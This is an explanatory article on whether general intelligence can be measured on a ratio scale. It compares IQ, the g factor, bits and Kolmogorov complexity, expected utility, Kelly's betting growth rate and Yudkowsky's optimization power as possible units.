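# Can general intelligence be measured on a ratio scale, and in what units?

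## What a ratio scale requires, and why IQ is not one

General intelligence is the ability to do well across many kinds of mental task, such as reasoning, learning, planning and solving unfamiliar problems. Tests of it usually produce an IQ, a score that compares a person with others, normally of the same age. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of them. An IQ does not measure an amount of intelligence the way kilograms measure an amount of mass, so it can't be used to work out whether one person, animal or machine is twice as intelligent as another.

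A ratio scale is one on which "twice as much" has a meaning. Mass, length and duration all have ratio scales. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several for intelligence, with units that include the bit, the second and the hour of human work.

A ratio scale would help in judging whether training raises intelligence. Several experiments had reported that short courses of memory training did so, based on higher test scores after the course. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, objected that a rise in a test score is not like a rise in body weight. A student who takes an exam while ill and again when well will score higher without having become more intelligent. Similarly, someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. Haier concluded that a compelling case for increased intelligence would need a ratio scale, and that no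 such scale yet existed.

### Four kinds of scale

The vocabulary for this question comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether a sensation such as loudness could be measured, and its 19 members remained about as divided as when they started. In response, Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) distinguished several kinds of scale by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. These changes are called admissible transformations. The fewer of them a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry.

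| Scale | What the numbers record | Admissible transformation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order as well | Any x′ = f(x) where f always increases | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences as well | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Equal ratios as well | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length, kelvin |

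Temperature shows the difference between the last three scales. Someone who can only feel by hand which of three baths is warmer has an ordinal scale, and can number the baths 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 50 equally well. A Celsius thermometer has an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit, where each is 18 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because that ratio depends on the choice of temperature scale. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50.

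The kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. On that scale, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293 kelvin, so the second temperature is about 3.5% higher than the first. Twenty kelvin is twice 10 kelvin, and an ideal gas in a sealed, rigid container exerts twice as much pressure at 20 kelvin as at 10. Changing the size of the degree would not change that ratio.

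The same caution applies to pain ratings. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022) gives the example of a hospital patient who rates pain at eight one day and four the next. A doctor can conclude that the pain has fallen, but not that it has halved or that it has fallen by four units.

A ratio scale of intelligence would need a zero that means no intelligence, a unit, and a reason to say that equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in intelligence.

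The zero has not mattered much for most work with people. Stevens remarked that human attributes, like everyday temperatures, usually lie far above zero compared with how much they vary, and he saw no need to define zero intelligence. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* argues that AI systems differ because their computing power and time can go down to nothing. Its scales start from a task that demands nothing, and a task at level 6 is meant to be twice as demanding as one at level 3. The scales in use fall short of this aim. They run from 0 to 5, because neither people nor language models can easily make finer distinctions from a single rubric, and those distinctions are ordinal.

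A unit is a particular amount of a quantity, chosen by convention, and any other amount of that quantity can be expressed as a ratio to it. The kilogram is a particular amount of mass, and the metre is a particular length. A unit of intelligence would likewise have to be a particular amount of intelligence.

Equal steps are the hardest requirement. Moffat defends turning ordered categories into numbers as long as there is an outside reason for each number, and gives professors' salaries as an example. If four ranks of professor earn 700, 750, 850 and 1,000 dollars a week, the step in pay from the second rank to the third is twice the step from the first to the second, but this doesn't show that the gap in scholarship is also larger. Anyone who borrows a unit for intelligence from money, time or information gets equal steps in that quantity, but still has to show that the quantity is intelligence.

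A ratio scale does not require physical addition. Nobody knows how to combine two minds so that their intelligence adds up, as two weights do in one pan, but that does not rule out a ratio scale of intelligence. Part of the British committee thought that talk of measuring sensation was meaningless without something like physical addition. Stevens disagreed. He wrote that with three suitable balances, one could make a set of standard weights without ever putting two weights in the same pan. His sone scale of loudness relied on listeners' judgments of the ratio of one tone's loudness to another's.

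### From right answers to an IQ

A modern IQ begins as a raw score, usually a count of right answers or a weighted sum of them. The test maker gives the same test to a norm group, a sample chosen to represent the population the test taker will be compared with. *The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of guidelines for test makers, cites a rule of thumb of at least 400 people per population when the test maker calculates each population's norms separately.

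Suppose that a woman of 30 gets 41 answers right out of 60, and that 336 of the 400 people in her norm group got fewer. Her rank puts her above 84% of them. The test maker then finds the point on a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, that has 84% of the area below it. That point lies one standard deviation above the middle (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The last step is to rescale so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15, and the woman's IQ comes out at 115. In symbols:

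IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of the norm group who scored below her, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a position on the normal curve. Practical methods adjust p slightly for ties and sample size, and newer ones fit smooth curves across ages, but the idea is the same. For a simpler kind of IQ, the test maker skips the ranking, subtracts the group's average from each raw score and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps the shape of the raw score distribution.

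In the ranked version, only the order of the raw scores affects IQ. If the test maker squared everybody's raw score before starting, every IQ would be the same. The spacing between IQs therefore comes from the normal curve, and a different curve would give a different spacing. The table below gives four people three scores each, and all three scores rank them in the same order. The last column is an invented scale that doubles with every standard deviation.

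| IQ | Percentile | Share scoring higher | Doubling scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 115 | 84.1 | 1 in 6 | 2 |
| 130 | 97.7 | 1 in 44 | 4 |
| 145 | 99.87 | 1 in 741 | 8 |

The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 IQ points. In percentiles, the lower step covers 34 points and the upper one only about 2. On the doubling scale, the lower step is 1 and the upper one is 4. All three columns fit the test results perfectly, so the results give no reason to prefer one of them.

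Percentiles do not show whether 15 IQ points at the top of the scale represent more or less intelligence than 15 points in the middle. Suppose that men in some country average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, and that their heights follow a normal curve. Growing from 175 to 182 would take a man past 34% of the others, and growing from 189 to 196 past only 2%, yet both are 7 centimetres. We know this because we can measure height with a tape, regardless of how many people there are of each height. For intelligence we have only the ranks. Haier says that a change from 100 to 103 is not the same as one from 133 to 136, which is right if it means that we have no grounds for equating them. We do not know how much they differ, or in which direction.

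Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Misuse of IQ Scores* that the standard deviation is not a unit of measurement. It describes how spread out a set of scores is, so a score one standard deviation above average gives a person's position in a group, not how much of the ability the person has. They doubt that a rise from 65 to 80 represents the same gain as a rise from 100 to 115. They are concerned about schools that diagnose learning disabilities by comparing a child's scores on several tests. These comparisons can go wrong when a subtest's scale is coarse. On a subtest with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, for example, a score of 8 covers the 21st to the 30th percentile, which corresponds to IQs from 88 to 92. If the cut-off for a weakness is 90, the same 8 can fall on either side of it.

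IQ also lacks a true zero. An IQ of 0 would lie 6.67 standard deviations below average, where the normal curve places roughly one person in 77 billion. It is only a very rare rank, and anyone ranked lower would have a negative IQ. *Why and When You Should Avoid Using z-scores in Graphs* points out that standardising removes a true zero even if the raw measure had one. For example, if two people respond to a signal in 300 and 600 milliseconds, the second takes twice as long. In a group with an average of 450 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 75, their standard scores are −2 and +2, which no longer show that ratio.

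IQ started out as a ratio, and the Q stands for quotient. Binet's method gave a child a mental age, the age at which a typical child does as well on the test, and the German psychologist William Stern divided it by the child's actual age. A child of 8 who performs like a typical child of 10 has a quotient of 10/8, which is multiplied by 100 to give 125. Although actual age is on a ratio scale, mental age only orders children by which age group they resemble. A child with a mental age of 10 does not have twice the intelligence of a child with a mental age of 5, just as a typical ten-year-old is not twice as tall as a typical five-year-old. Because mental age is only ordinal, dividing it by actual age does not put the quotient on a ratio scale.

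The quotient also fails for adults. Raw scores rise almost in a straight line up to about age 15 and then level off (Jensen, 1998, *The g Factor*), so an average 32-year-old who performs like a typical 16-year-old would get an IQ of 50. Test makers replaced the quotient with the ranked score but kept the name IQ. Binet knew that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence, according to *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* by the psychologist Joel Michell. Michell doubts that mental traits are quantities at all.

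### The case for calling IQ an interval scale

Many psychologists accept that IQ has no true zero but hold that its points are equal in size, which would make it an interval scale, like Celsius. Haier calls it one, as did Arthur Jensen, a prominent and controversial intelligence researcher. Jensen reasoned that many genes each affect intelligence slightly, and that a trait with many small, independent influences tends to follow a normal curve, as height roughly does. If intelligence has that shape in the population, fitting test scores to a normal curve restores the true spacing, and a 15-point gap represents the same difference in intelligence anywhere on the scale.

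The argument is valid, but it depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which IQ scores cannot support because test makers calibrate them to follow a normal curve. The mathematician Richard Hamming, quoted in the blog post *Experts Weigh In* (2021), called the definition of IQ "as circular as you could wish" because the calibration makes intelligence normally distributed and people then report that it is normally distributed.

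The argument from many small causes is also circular. Small influences produce a normal curve if they add, but if they multiply, so that each favourable gene raises ability by a few percent, they produce a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, something like the doubling scale in the table above. Finding out whether they add or multiply already requires a scale with equal units. People had such a scale for height before they discovered that heights follow a bell curve. Jensen also acknowledged that some low scores have a single large cause, such as a chromosomal anomaly or brain damage, and the argument does not apply to those scores.

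Haier's description of IQ scores does not fit the interval label well. By Stevens's definition, a 3-point difference is the same size anywhere on an interval scale, but Haier denies that this is true of IQ. He also writes that the scores only estimate a rank order, which is what an ordinal scale does. Stevens seems to have been undecided. In 1946 he listed intelligence among the ordinal scales, though he said that such scales are attempts to approximate interval ones. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table in which he put standard scores in the interval row, followed by a question mark.

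Current guidance from Timmerman and colleagues treats scores like IQ as ordinal unless the test maker can justify a claim of equal intervals. They note that transforming raw scores cannot raise their level of measurement. They allow exceptions if the raw scores already have equal steps and a normal shape, or if the scores fit an item response model. Models of this kind, which include the Rasch model, relate a person's score to the chance of answering each question correctly. Such conditions can be checked against data, and *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* refines one method of checking. Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues were already looking for "truly equal units" in the 1920s, in *The Measurement of Intelligence*.

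IQ is still useful because it predicts school results and job performance. Beaujean and colleagues accept that treating it as an interval scale probably does little harm to correlations across a large group. Stevens thought that outlawing averages of ordinal scores would serve no good purpose, since such averages often lead to fruitful results. A ranking can predict very well, but it can't measure how much intelligence a person has.

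### Why g brings no unit with it

A unit might come from whatever lies behind the scores. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem quite different. He inferred a common factor, which he called g. Haier stresses that g and IQ are not the same, because an IQ is a score on a particular test, and tests differ in how well they reflect g.

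In the simplest version of the method, a person's score on test j is

score = average on test j + (loading of test j × g) + remainder

A test's loading measures how strongly the test reflects the common factor, g. Researchers choose the loadings that best account for the correlations among the tests. Doubling everybody's g and halving every loading leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does adding 10 to everybody's g and lowering each test's constant to compensate. The data therefore do not determine the size of the unit or the position of the zero, and researchers set both by convention, usually by giving g an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A g score, like an IQ score, is then a person's position in a group.

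A deeper reason is that a correlation depends only on how people differ from one another, relative to the group's average and spread. If everyone's score on every test rose by 50%, the correlations would not change, and an analysis of the new scores would give everyone the same g as before. Jensen, one of g's strongest defenders, says that g depends essentially on variance between persons, and that a trait in which people do not vary will not show up. He compares this to measuring the bodies of Miss Universe contestants, which would give fewer and smaller factors than measuring randomly chosen people. Factor analysis would likewise find no g in a thousand identical copies of a very capable program.

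Jensen also reports that g accounts for less of the variation in test scores in the upper half of the population than in the lower half, although scores vary equally in both halves. A one-point difference in IQ therefore seems to depend less on g, on average, between two high scorers than between two low scorers.

### Bits, entropy and the length of programs

Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon set out in 1948, measures information on a scale with a true zero and a unit, the bit. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true, such as whether a tossed coin landed heads or tails. Identifying one card among 32 equally likely cards halves the number of possible cards five times, so it gives 5 bits. In general, learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits.

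An event that was certain to happen gives 0 bits, meaning no information. Information from independent events adds, so a coin toss and a card together give 6 bits. Some writers use nats instead of bits, and since one nat is about 1.44 bits, converting between them only takes multiplication. By Stevens's test, information is therefore measured on a ratio scale, but it takes a further argument to show that intelligence can be too.

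Entropy is the average information, in bits, in the outcome of a random source. For a source whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because most tosses turn out as expected.

Entropy applies to a source with known probabilities, not to a single object such as a novel or a string of digits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a single object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a stated computer. A million-character string that repeats 01 has very low complexity because a very short program can print it ("write 01 half a million times"). A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself, so its complexity is close to a million bits.

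No method can compute this number for every string. If one existed, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, finding a short program that prints a string shows that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but one generally cannot prove that no shorter program exists.

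The definition also mentions a stated computer, the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. If U and V are two universal machines, meaning machines that can run any program given a suitable translation, there is a constant c such that for every object x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) is the complexity of x on machine U. The proof is short. Somebody writes an interpreter, a program for U that lets it run programs meant for V. Any program for V then works on U with the interpreter attached in front, at the cost of the interpreter's length. The same works in the other direction, and c is the longer of the two interpreters. It depends on the machines and not on x.

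The choice of machine therefore hardly matters for very large objects. If the interpreter is 10,000 bits long, switching machines can change a complexity of a billion bits by at most a thousandth of one percent. For small objects, the choice can matter a great deal. If one pattern takes 500 bits on U and another takes 2,000, the second is four times as complex on U, but the theorem allows the order to be reversed on V. No formula converts complexity on U to complexity on V as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the shift can differ from one object to the next and the theorem only limits its size.

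## Expected utility from a given amount of information and time

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, proposed measuring intelligence using bits and seconds, as an alternative to IQ, which gives only a position on a bell curve. The commenter offered two versions of the proposal, both as intuitions with no formal work behind them.

In the first version, intelligence has units of entropy divided by Kolmogorov complexity times time. IQ tests, especially those meant not to favour speakers of one language, mostly involve finding patterns, which the commenter saw as extracting a signal from noisy data. In the second version, intelligence is a simple function of the utility an agent can expect from its behaviour, given n bits of input and t seconds to think. An agent is any system that receives inputs and chooses actions, and utility is a number for how good an outcome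 is.

### The bits cancel

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both in bits, so the units of the first version are

bits / (bits × seconds) = 1/second

This is a rate whose unit is inverse time, such as 1/second. Rates have a true zero and a free choice of unit, so the first version passes Stevens's test. But a rate must count something per unit of time, and nothing remains to be counted once the bits cancel.

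Suppose a radio operator receives a noisy recording with an entropy of 1,000 bits and takes 2 seconds to find a pattern in it that a 100-bit program could generate. The operator's score is 1,000/(100 × 2), or 5 per second. A colleague who finds the same pattern in 1 second scores 10 per second. Entropy and complexity are the same for both, so the comparison depends only on speed. If the first operator then takes 2 seconds to find a pattern that requires a 500-bit program in another 1,000-bit recording, the score falls to 1 per second, although the more complex pattern was presumably harder to find.

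Perhaps the commenter meant the complexity of the solver instead of the pattern. The formula would then give a high score to a short program that deals with a lot of data quickly. But adding a library of openings to a chess program makes it longer, so its score could fall as its play improved. A short program isn't necessarily capable, either. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, imagines a single self-replicating strand of RNA from which all the life on a planet will evolve. Even if the strand in some sense already contains that future ecology, the ecology can do far more in a given time.

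On a third reading, both quantities come from the same input. For long data from a source with simple, known probabilities, the average Kolmogorov complexity is almost equal to the entropy, so their ratio is about 1 and the score is about one divided by the time taken.

The commenter expected that converting the measure to units of one average human would require a constant as large as Avogadro's number, the roughly 6 × 10²³ particles in a mole. A constant of any size only changes the unit, so there would still be nothing to count.

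### A surface instead of a number

The second version counts the value of what the agent achieves. To make it exact, an examiner has to choose a set of tasks and assign a utility to every possible outcome. Then U_A(n, t) is the average utility that agent A achieves on tasks with n bits of input and t seconds of thinking time.

This is a function of two variables, n and t, so its graph is a surface. Two agents' surfaces can cross, as in this invented example.

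| Input | Time | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1 second | 6 | 2 |
| 100 bits | 1 hour | 7 | 7 |
| 10,000 bits | 1 second | 6 | 1 |
| 10,000 bits | 1 hour | 8 | 20 |

A reacts well but gains little from extra time, while B is slow and thorough. The plain average of the four rows is 6.75 for A and 7.5 for B. If the one-second tasks count three times as much as the hour-long ones, the averages become about 6.4 and 4.5, which puts A ahead of B. Somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine which agent is rated more intelligent.

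Dividing the utility by the bits and the seconds still gives a result that depends on the row. B earns 0.02 per bit per second in the first row and about 0.00002 in the second.

A single number would be enough if every agent's surface had the same shape, so that

U_A(n, t) = c_A × f(n, t)

with the same function f for everyone. If A's constant were twice B's, A would achieve twice as much as B at every combination of information and time. Real agents do not seem to be like this. A pocket calculator beats almost anyone at long division with one second to work in, and an extra hour adds nothing to what it can do.

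The number of bits is also a poor measure of how useful the input is. The results of a thousand coin tosses contain 1,000 bits but don't help forecast tomorrow's weather. U(n, t) therefore depends heavily on which n bits the examiner supplies.

### Why utility has no natural zero

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

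If the three utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should now leave it at home. Expected utility needs more than an ordinal scale because the spacing between outcomes affects the decision.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how preferences can determine that spacing. They considered a person's preferences among lotteries, which give prizes with stated probabilities. They proved that if these preferences obey certain axioms, each prize can be assigned a utility so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One axiom is that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z.

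We can assign utility 0 to getting wet and 1 to having free hands, then offer the walker a choice between carrying the umbrella for certain and a lottery that gives free hands with probability p and getting wet otherwise. The utility of carrying the umbrella is the p at which the walker is indifferent between the two. This p is 1/2 for the first set of utilities above and 1/3 for the second, so the two sets describe people with different preferences.

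The 0 and the 1 at the ends were arbitrary. If they were 32 and 212 instead, the first walker's umbrella would have a utility of 122, halfway between them, and every decision would stay the same. In general, replacing every utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, leaves all the preferences unchanged. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also shows that no other change does so. An interval scale allows these same transformations, so utility is like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

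Ratios of utilities are therefore meaningless. In the first row of the two agents' table, A scored 6 and B scored 2, but this does not make A three times as able, because adding 10 to every utility would change the scores to 16 and 12.

The theorem also applies to only one set of preferences at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares equating Alice's 10 units of utility with Bob's 10 to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. To compare agents, the examiner would have to score them all with a single utility function. For general intelligence, that would mean deciding how much a well-played game of chess is worth compared with a correct diagnosis.

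### What a baseline would repair

The missing zero has a simple remedy. The examiner can run a very simple agent on the same tasks, such as one that acts at random or does nothing, and subtract its score from everyone else's. If U₀ is the baseline score, the comparison between A and B becomes

(U_A − U₀) / (U_B − U₀)

Subtracting cancels the arbitrary constant b, and dividing cancels the arbitrary multiplier a. If a random agent scored 1 in the first row of the table, A's gain over it would be 5 and B's would be 1, a ratio of 5. Doubling every utility and adding 10 changes the scores of A, B and the random agent to 22, 14 and 12. The gains become 10 and 2, so the ratio is still 5.

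The new zero means doing as well as the baseline, so it depends on which baseline the examiner picks. If an inactive agent would have scored 0 in that row, A's gain over inaction is only three times B's. Acting at random can also be worse than doing nothing, such as when pressing a car's pedals. A random agent's score also depends on the list of actions it chooses from. For example, it always produces a word if it picks from a dictionary, but rarely does if it picks individual keys.

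Setting a baseline does not solve the other difficulties. The two surfaces still cross, and there is still no exchange rate between a unit of utility in chess and one in medicine. Equal gains in utility may also reflect very different gains in ability. If a task pays 100 for a working bridge and nothing for one that collapses, a slightly better engineer might earn 100 more than one whose bridge collapses, and a far better engineer would earn the same 100.

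### Whose goals count

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that utility introduces goals and values, and asked what it had to do with Kolmogorov complexity. The objection has some merit, because if the examiner's utility function rewards winning, a grandmaster who deliberately loses to a child gets the lowest possible score as a result of the grandmaster's goal rather than a lack of skill.

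One reply is that people already judge ability relative to goals. *Belief in Intelligence*, another essay by Yudkowsky, considers a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, and a weaker opponent. Yudkowsky is confident that Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve. The probability he assigns to a win reflects how much better he thinks Kasparov is. IQ tests also assume a goal, since they only work if the test-taker wants to answer correctly.

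The examiner could also set the goal and offer a reward for reaching it, which works as far as the agent cares about the reward. A more ambitious answer is to average over many goals. The universal intelligence measure does this by averaging an agent's reward across all computable environments, although any such average needs weights. These replies justify including goals in the measure, but it then measures an agent's success at stated goals that the agent is trying to reach.

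### Where money and information share a unit

In one special case, an agent's gains can be measured in bits. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) wanted to value a communication channel that makes errors. He considered using von Neumann's utility theory to assign a cost to each error, but objected that these costs would generally depend on things outside the channel, so their average could not be identified with an amount of information.

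Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games before anyone else knows them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler can double his money with every bet by betting all of it.

If the wire is right only 60% of the time, betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but the average comes from a few very lucky gamblers. After ten such bets, the average is about 6.2 times the starting money, while more than 99% of the gamblers are broke. Kelly therefore had the gambler bet a fixed fraction f of his current wealth. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If q is the chance that the wire is right, then over a long series of bets the number of doublings per bet settles down to

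G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

The fraction that makes G largest is f = 2q − 1. With that fraction, the formula becomes

G = 1 − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. This is also the information, in bits, that the wire provides about each game.

If the wire is right 60% of the time, the gambler should bet 20% of his wealth each time. His growth rate is then 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.8), which is 0.158 − 0.129, or about 0.029 doublings per bet. If the wire is right 90% of the time, he should bet 80%, and the same calculation gives 0.763 − 0.232, or about 0.531 doublings per bet.

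| Chance of being right | Share of wealth to bet | Doublings per bet | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | Never |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.189 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.531 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Even the small number for the 60% wire can produce a large gain over many bets. The online tutorial *The Kelly Criterion* considers 300 bets at those odds by someone who starts with 100 dollars. Betting one dollar each time would give an expected profit of 60 dollars. Betting 20% of current wealth each time would typically double the money between eight and nine times, turning the 100 dollars into about 42,000.

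Doublings per bet have a true zero. A wire that is right half the time carries no information, so the gambler should bet nothing and his wealth stays the same. If we added a constant to every figure, zero would no longer mean no growth. The unit is also constant. Going from 1 dollar to 2 is one doubling, as is going from a million to two million, and successive doublings add up. Counting triplings instead would only multiply every figure by 0.63. The 90% wire gives about 18 times as many doublings per bet as the 60% wire.

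The zero is the score of a gambler who does not bet. The base-2 logarithm of wealth has no true zero, because counting in cents instead of dollars adds about 6.64 to every gambler's figure. Subtracting the logarithm of wealth before the bets from the logarithm after them cancels that constant.

The same scale could fill in one cell of the table for U(n, t). Suppose two agents receive the same n bits of baseball statistics and have t seconds to pick a winner. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, and both bet the best fraction of their money, their scores are 0.029 and 0.531.

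### Why the result stays with the gambler

The factor of 18 depends on reinvesting the winnings. Kelly also described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. This gambler should maximise his expected profit, which is 20 cents a week with the 60% wire and 80 cents with the 90% wire, so the better wire is worth 4 times as much to him. Expected profit also has a true zero and a constant unit, so two legitimate ratio scales give different ratios for the same two wires.

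Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, and he stressed that it had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. Additivity is enough to define a rate of growth, but treating that growth as utility also requires assuming that each doubling is worth the same to the gambler. Someone who valued every extra dollar equally would bet everything each time, despite the near certainty of ruin. Kelly accepted that if the game ended after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune compared with being broke.

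He thought the theory might also apply to investors who could reinvest their profits and vary how much they put into each opportunity. Much of what people use intelligence for does not meet these conditions. A correct diagnosis, for example, does not give a doctor more to stake on the next patient. A related problem with long-run arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, so there may be no long run to average over.

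The gambler also has to know how reliable his wire is. If he thinks it is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 60%, he will bet 80% of his wealth and lose about 0.42 doublings per bet, which halves his money roughly every 2.4 bets and leaves him worse off than if he had no wire. The formula 1 − H(q) gives the most that anyone could gain from the information, and the gambler's actual growth can be far lower. This is a serious gap in a measure of intelligence, because intelligence includes turning information into good decisions.

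Kelly showed that if the bookmaker takes no cut, the wire adds the same number of bits to the best possible growth even when the odds are wrong. This no longer holds if the bookmaker takes a cut. For example, if a winning one-dollar bet brings a profit of only 90 cents, a gambler who is right 52% of the time should not bet, so his information earns him nothing.

Finally, a gambler's money can at most double on each even-money bet, because the result contains only one bit. The limit is higher for events with more outcomes. In a race between 32 equally likely horses at fair odds, a perfect tip multiplies the gambler's money by 32, which is five doublings. But the limit still depends on the race and not on the gambler, so two agents who always know the winner get the same score even if only one of them could design a vaccine.

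## How small a target an agent can hit, in bits

Kelly's bits measured what information was worth to a gambler. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure in bits that works for any goal, which he called optimization power. It measures how unlikely an outcome this good would have been without the agent.

Suppose that a city has 1,024 flats to let, and Ben ranks them all from best to worst. If he ends up in his favourite, only one flat in 1,024 is at least as good as the one he got. It takes ten halvings to get from 1,024 to 1, so he has achieved 10 bits of optimization. His second choice would have given him 9 bits and his fourth choice 8. In a city with 2,048 flats, his favourite would be worth 11 bits. In general,

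optimization power = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability that an outcome at least as good as the agent's would have occurred if nobody had tried to bring one about. If all outcomes are equally likely, p is the fraction of them that are at least as good.

The number of bits grows slowly because each additional bit only halves the size of the target. One outcome in a trillion is only about 40 bits, and Yudkowsky pointed out that a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would not come close to producing a play as good as Shakespeare's.

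### What a ranking gains over utilities

Ben's 10 bits depend only on the order in which he ranks the flats, not on how much more he likes one than the next. Two agents with different goals can each have a score based on their own rankings. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a follow-up by Yudkowsky, gives this as a reason not to define intelligence as average utility. It also rejects IQ as too tied to humans, comparing it to a "Fly-Q" test for aircraft standardised on the average pigeon.

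Unlike utility, the scale has a fixed zero, which is the worst outcome's score because every outcome is at least as good as it. Each further bit halves the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Bits can also be converted into the length of a random search. In a model from *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), a searcher draws options at random until one hits the target. If each draw has probability p of hitting, this takes 1/p draws on average, so a 10-bit target takes an average of 1,024 draws and an 11-bit target takes 2,048.

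Bits from independent problems add. If Ben also gets the best of 32 jobs, that adds 5 bits. His total is then 15 bits, equivalent to getting the best of 32,768 combinations of flat and job.

The choice of zero is open to question, because a tenant who picks a flat at random gets about 1.44 bits on average. Every flat except the worst scores above zero. Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) suggests subtracting what the system would have achieved by default. Suppose that Ana ranks the flats as Ben does and gets the 32nd best, which is worth 5 bits. Ben's score is twice hers, but subtracting 1.44 from both makes it 2.4 times hers.

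The measure also needs a rule for choosing the ranking of outcomes. Without one, anyone could look at the result of 30 coin tosses, say that some agent wanted exactly that sequence, and credit it with 30 bits. Yudkowsky requires that naming a goal save more bits in predicting events than it takes to state the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random chance does.

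### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence. One commenter on his post imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far less likely outcomes than Einstein, but is no more intelligent than before. Natural selection has also hit very small targets, but it took 3.85 billion years. Yudkowsky therefore defined intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, and suggested dividing the bits by the resources used.

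The unit then depends on the resource. Suppose that program A finds a 20-bit solution in 10 seconds using 1,000 joules, and program B finds a 15-bit solution in 5 seconds using 3,000 joules. B achieves more bits per second (3 versus 2), but A achieves more bits per joule (0.02 versus 0.005). Both rates are on ratio scales, yet they rank the programs in opposite orders.

A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* objected that a score in bits per second is proportional to clock speed, and that a desk calculator does not become intelligent if it runs a billion times faster. Counting operations instead of seconds avoids this problem. Prior knowledge, such as the idiot's password, is harder to count. If we measured it in bits and divided the score by it, the bits would cancel and leave a number without a unit.

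The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests AI systems on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its paper lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that could be measured, but the foundation chose to count the number of moves a player makes. Reasoning between moves does not count, so a system that computes for a month before each move can score as well as one that answers at once.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing bits by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that the division was handwaving. Yudkowsky compared a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably better designed.

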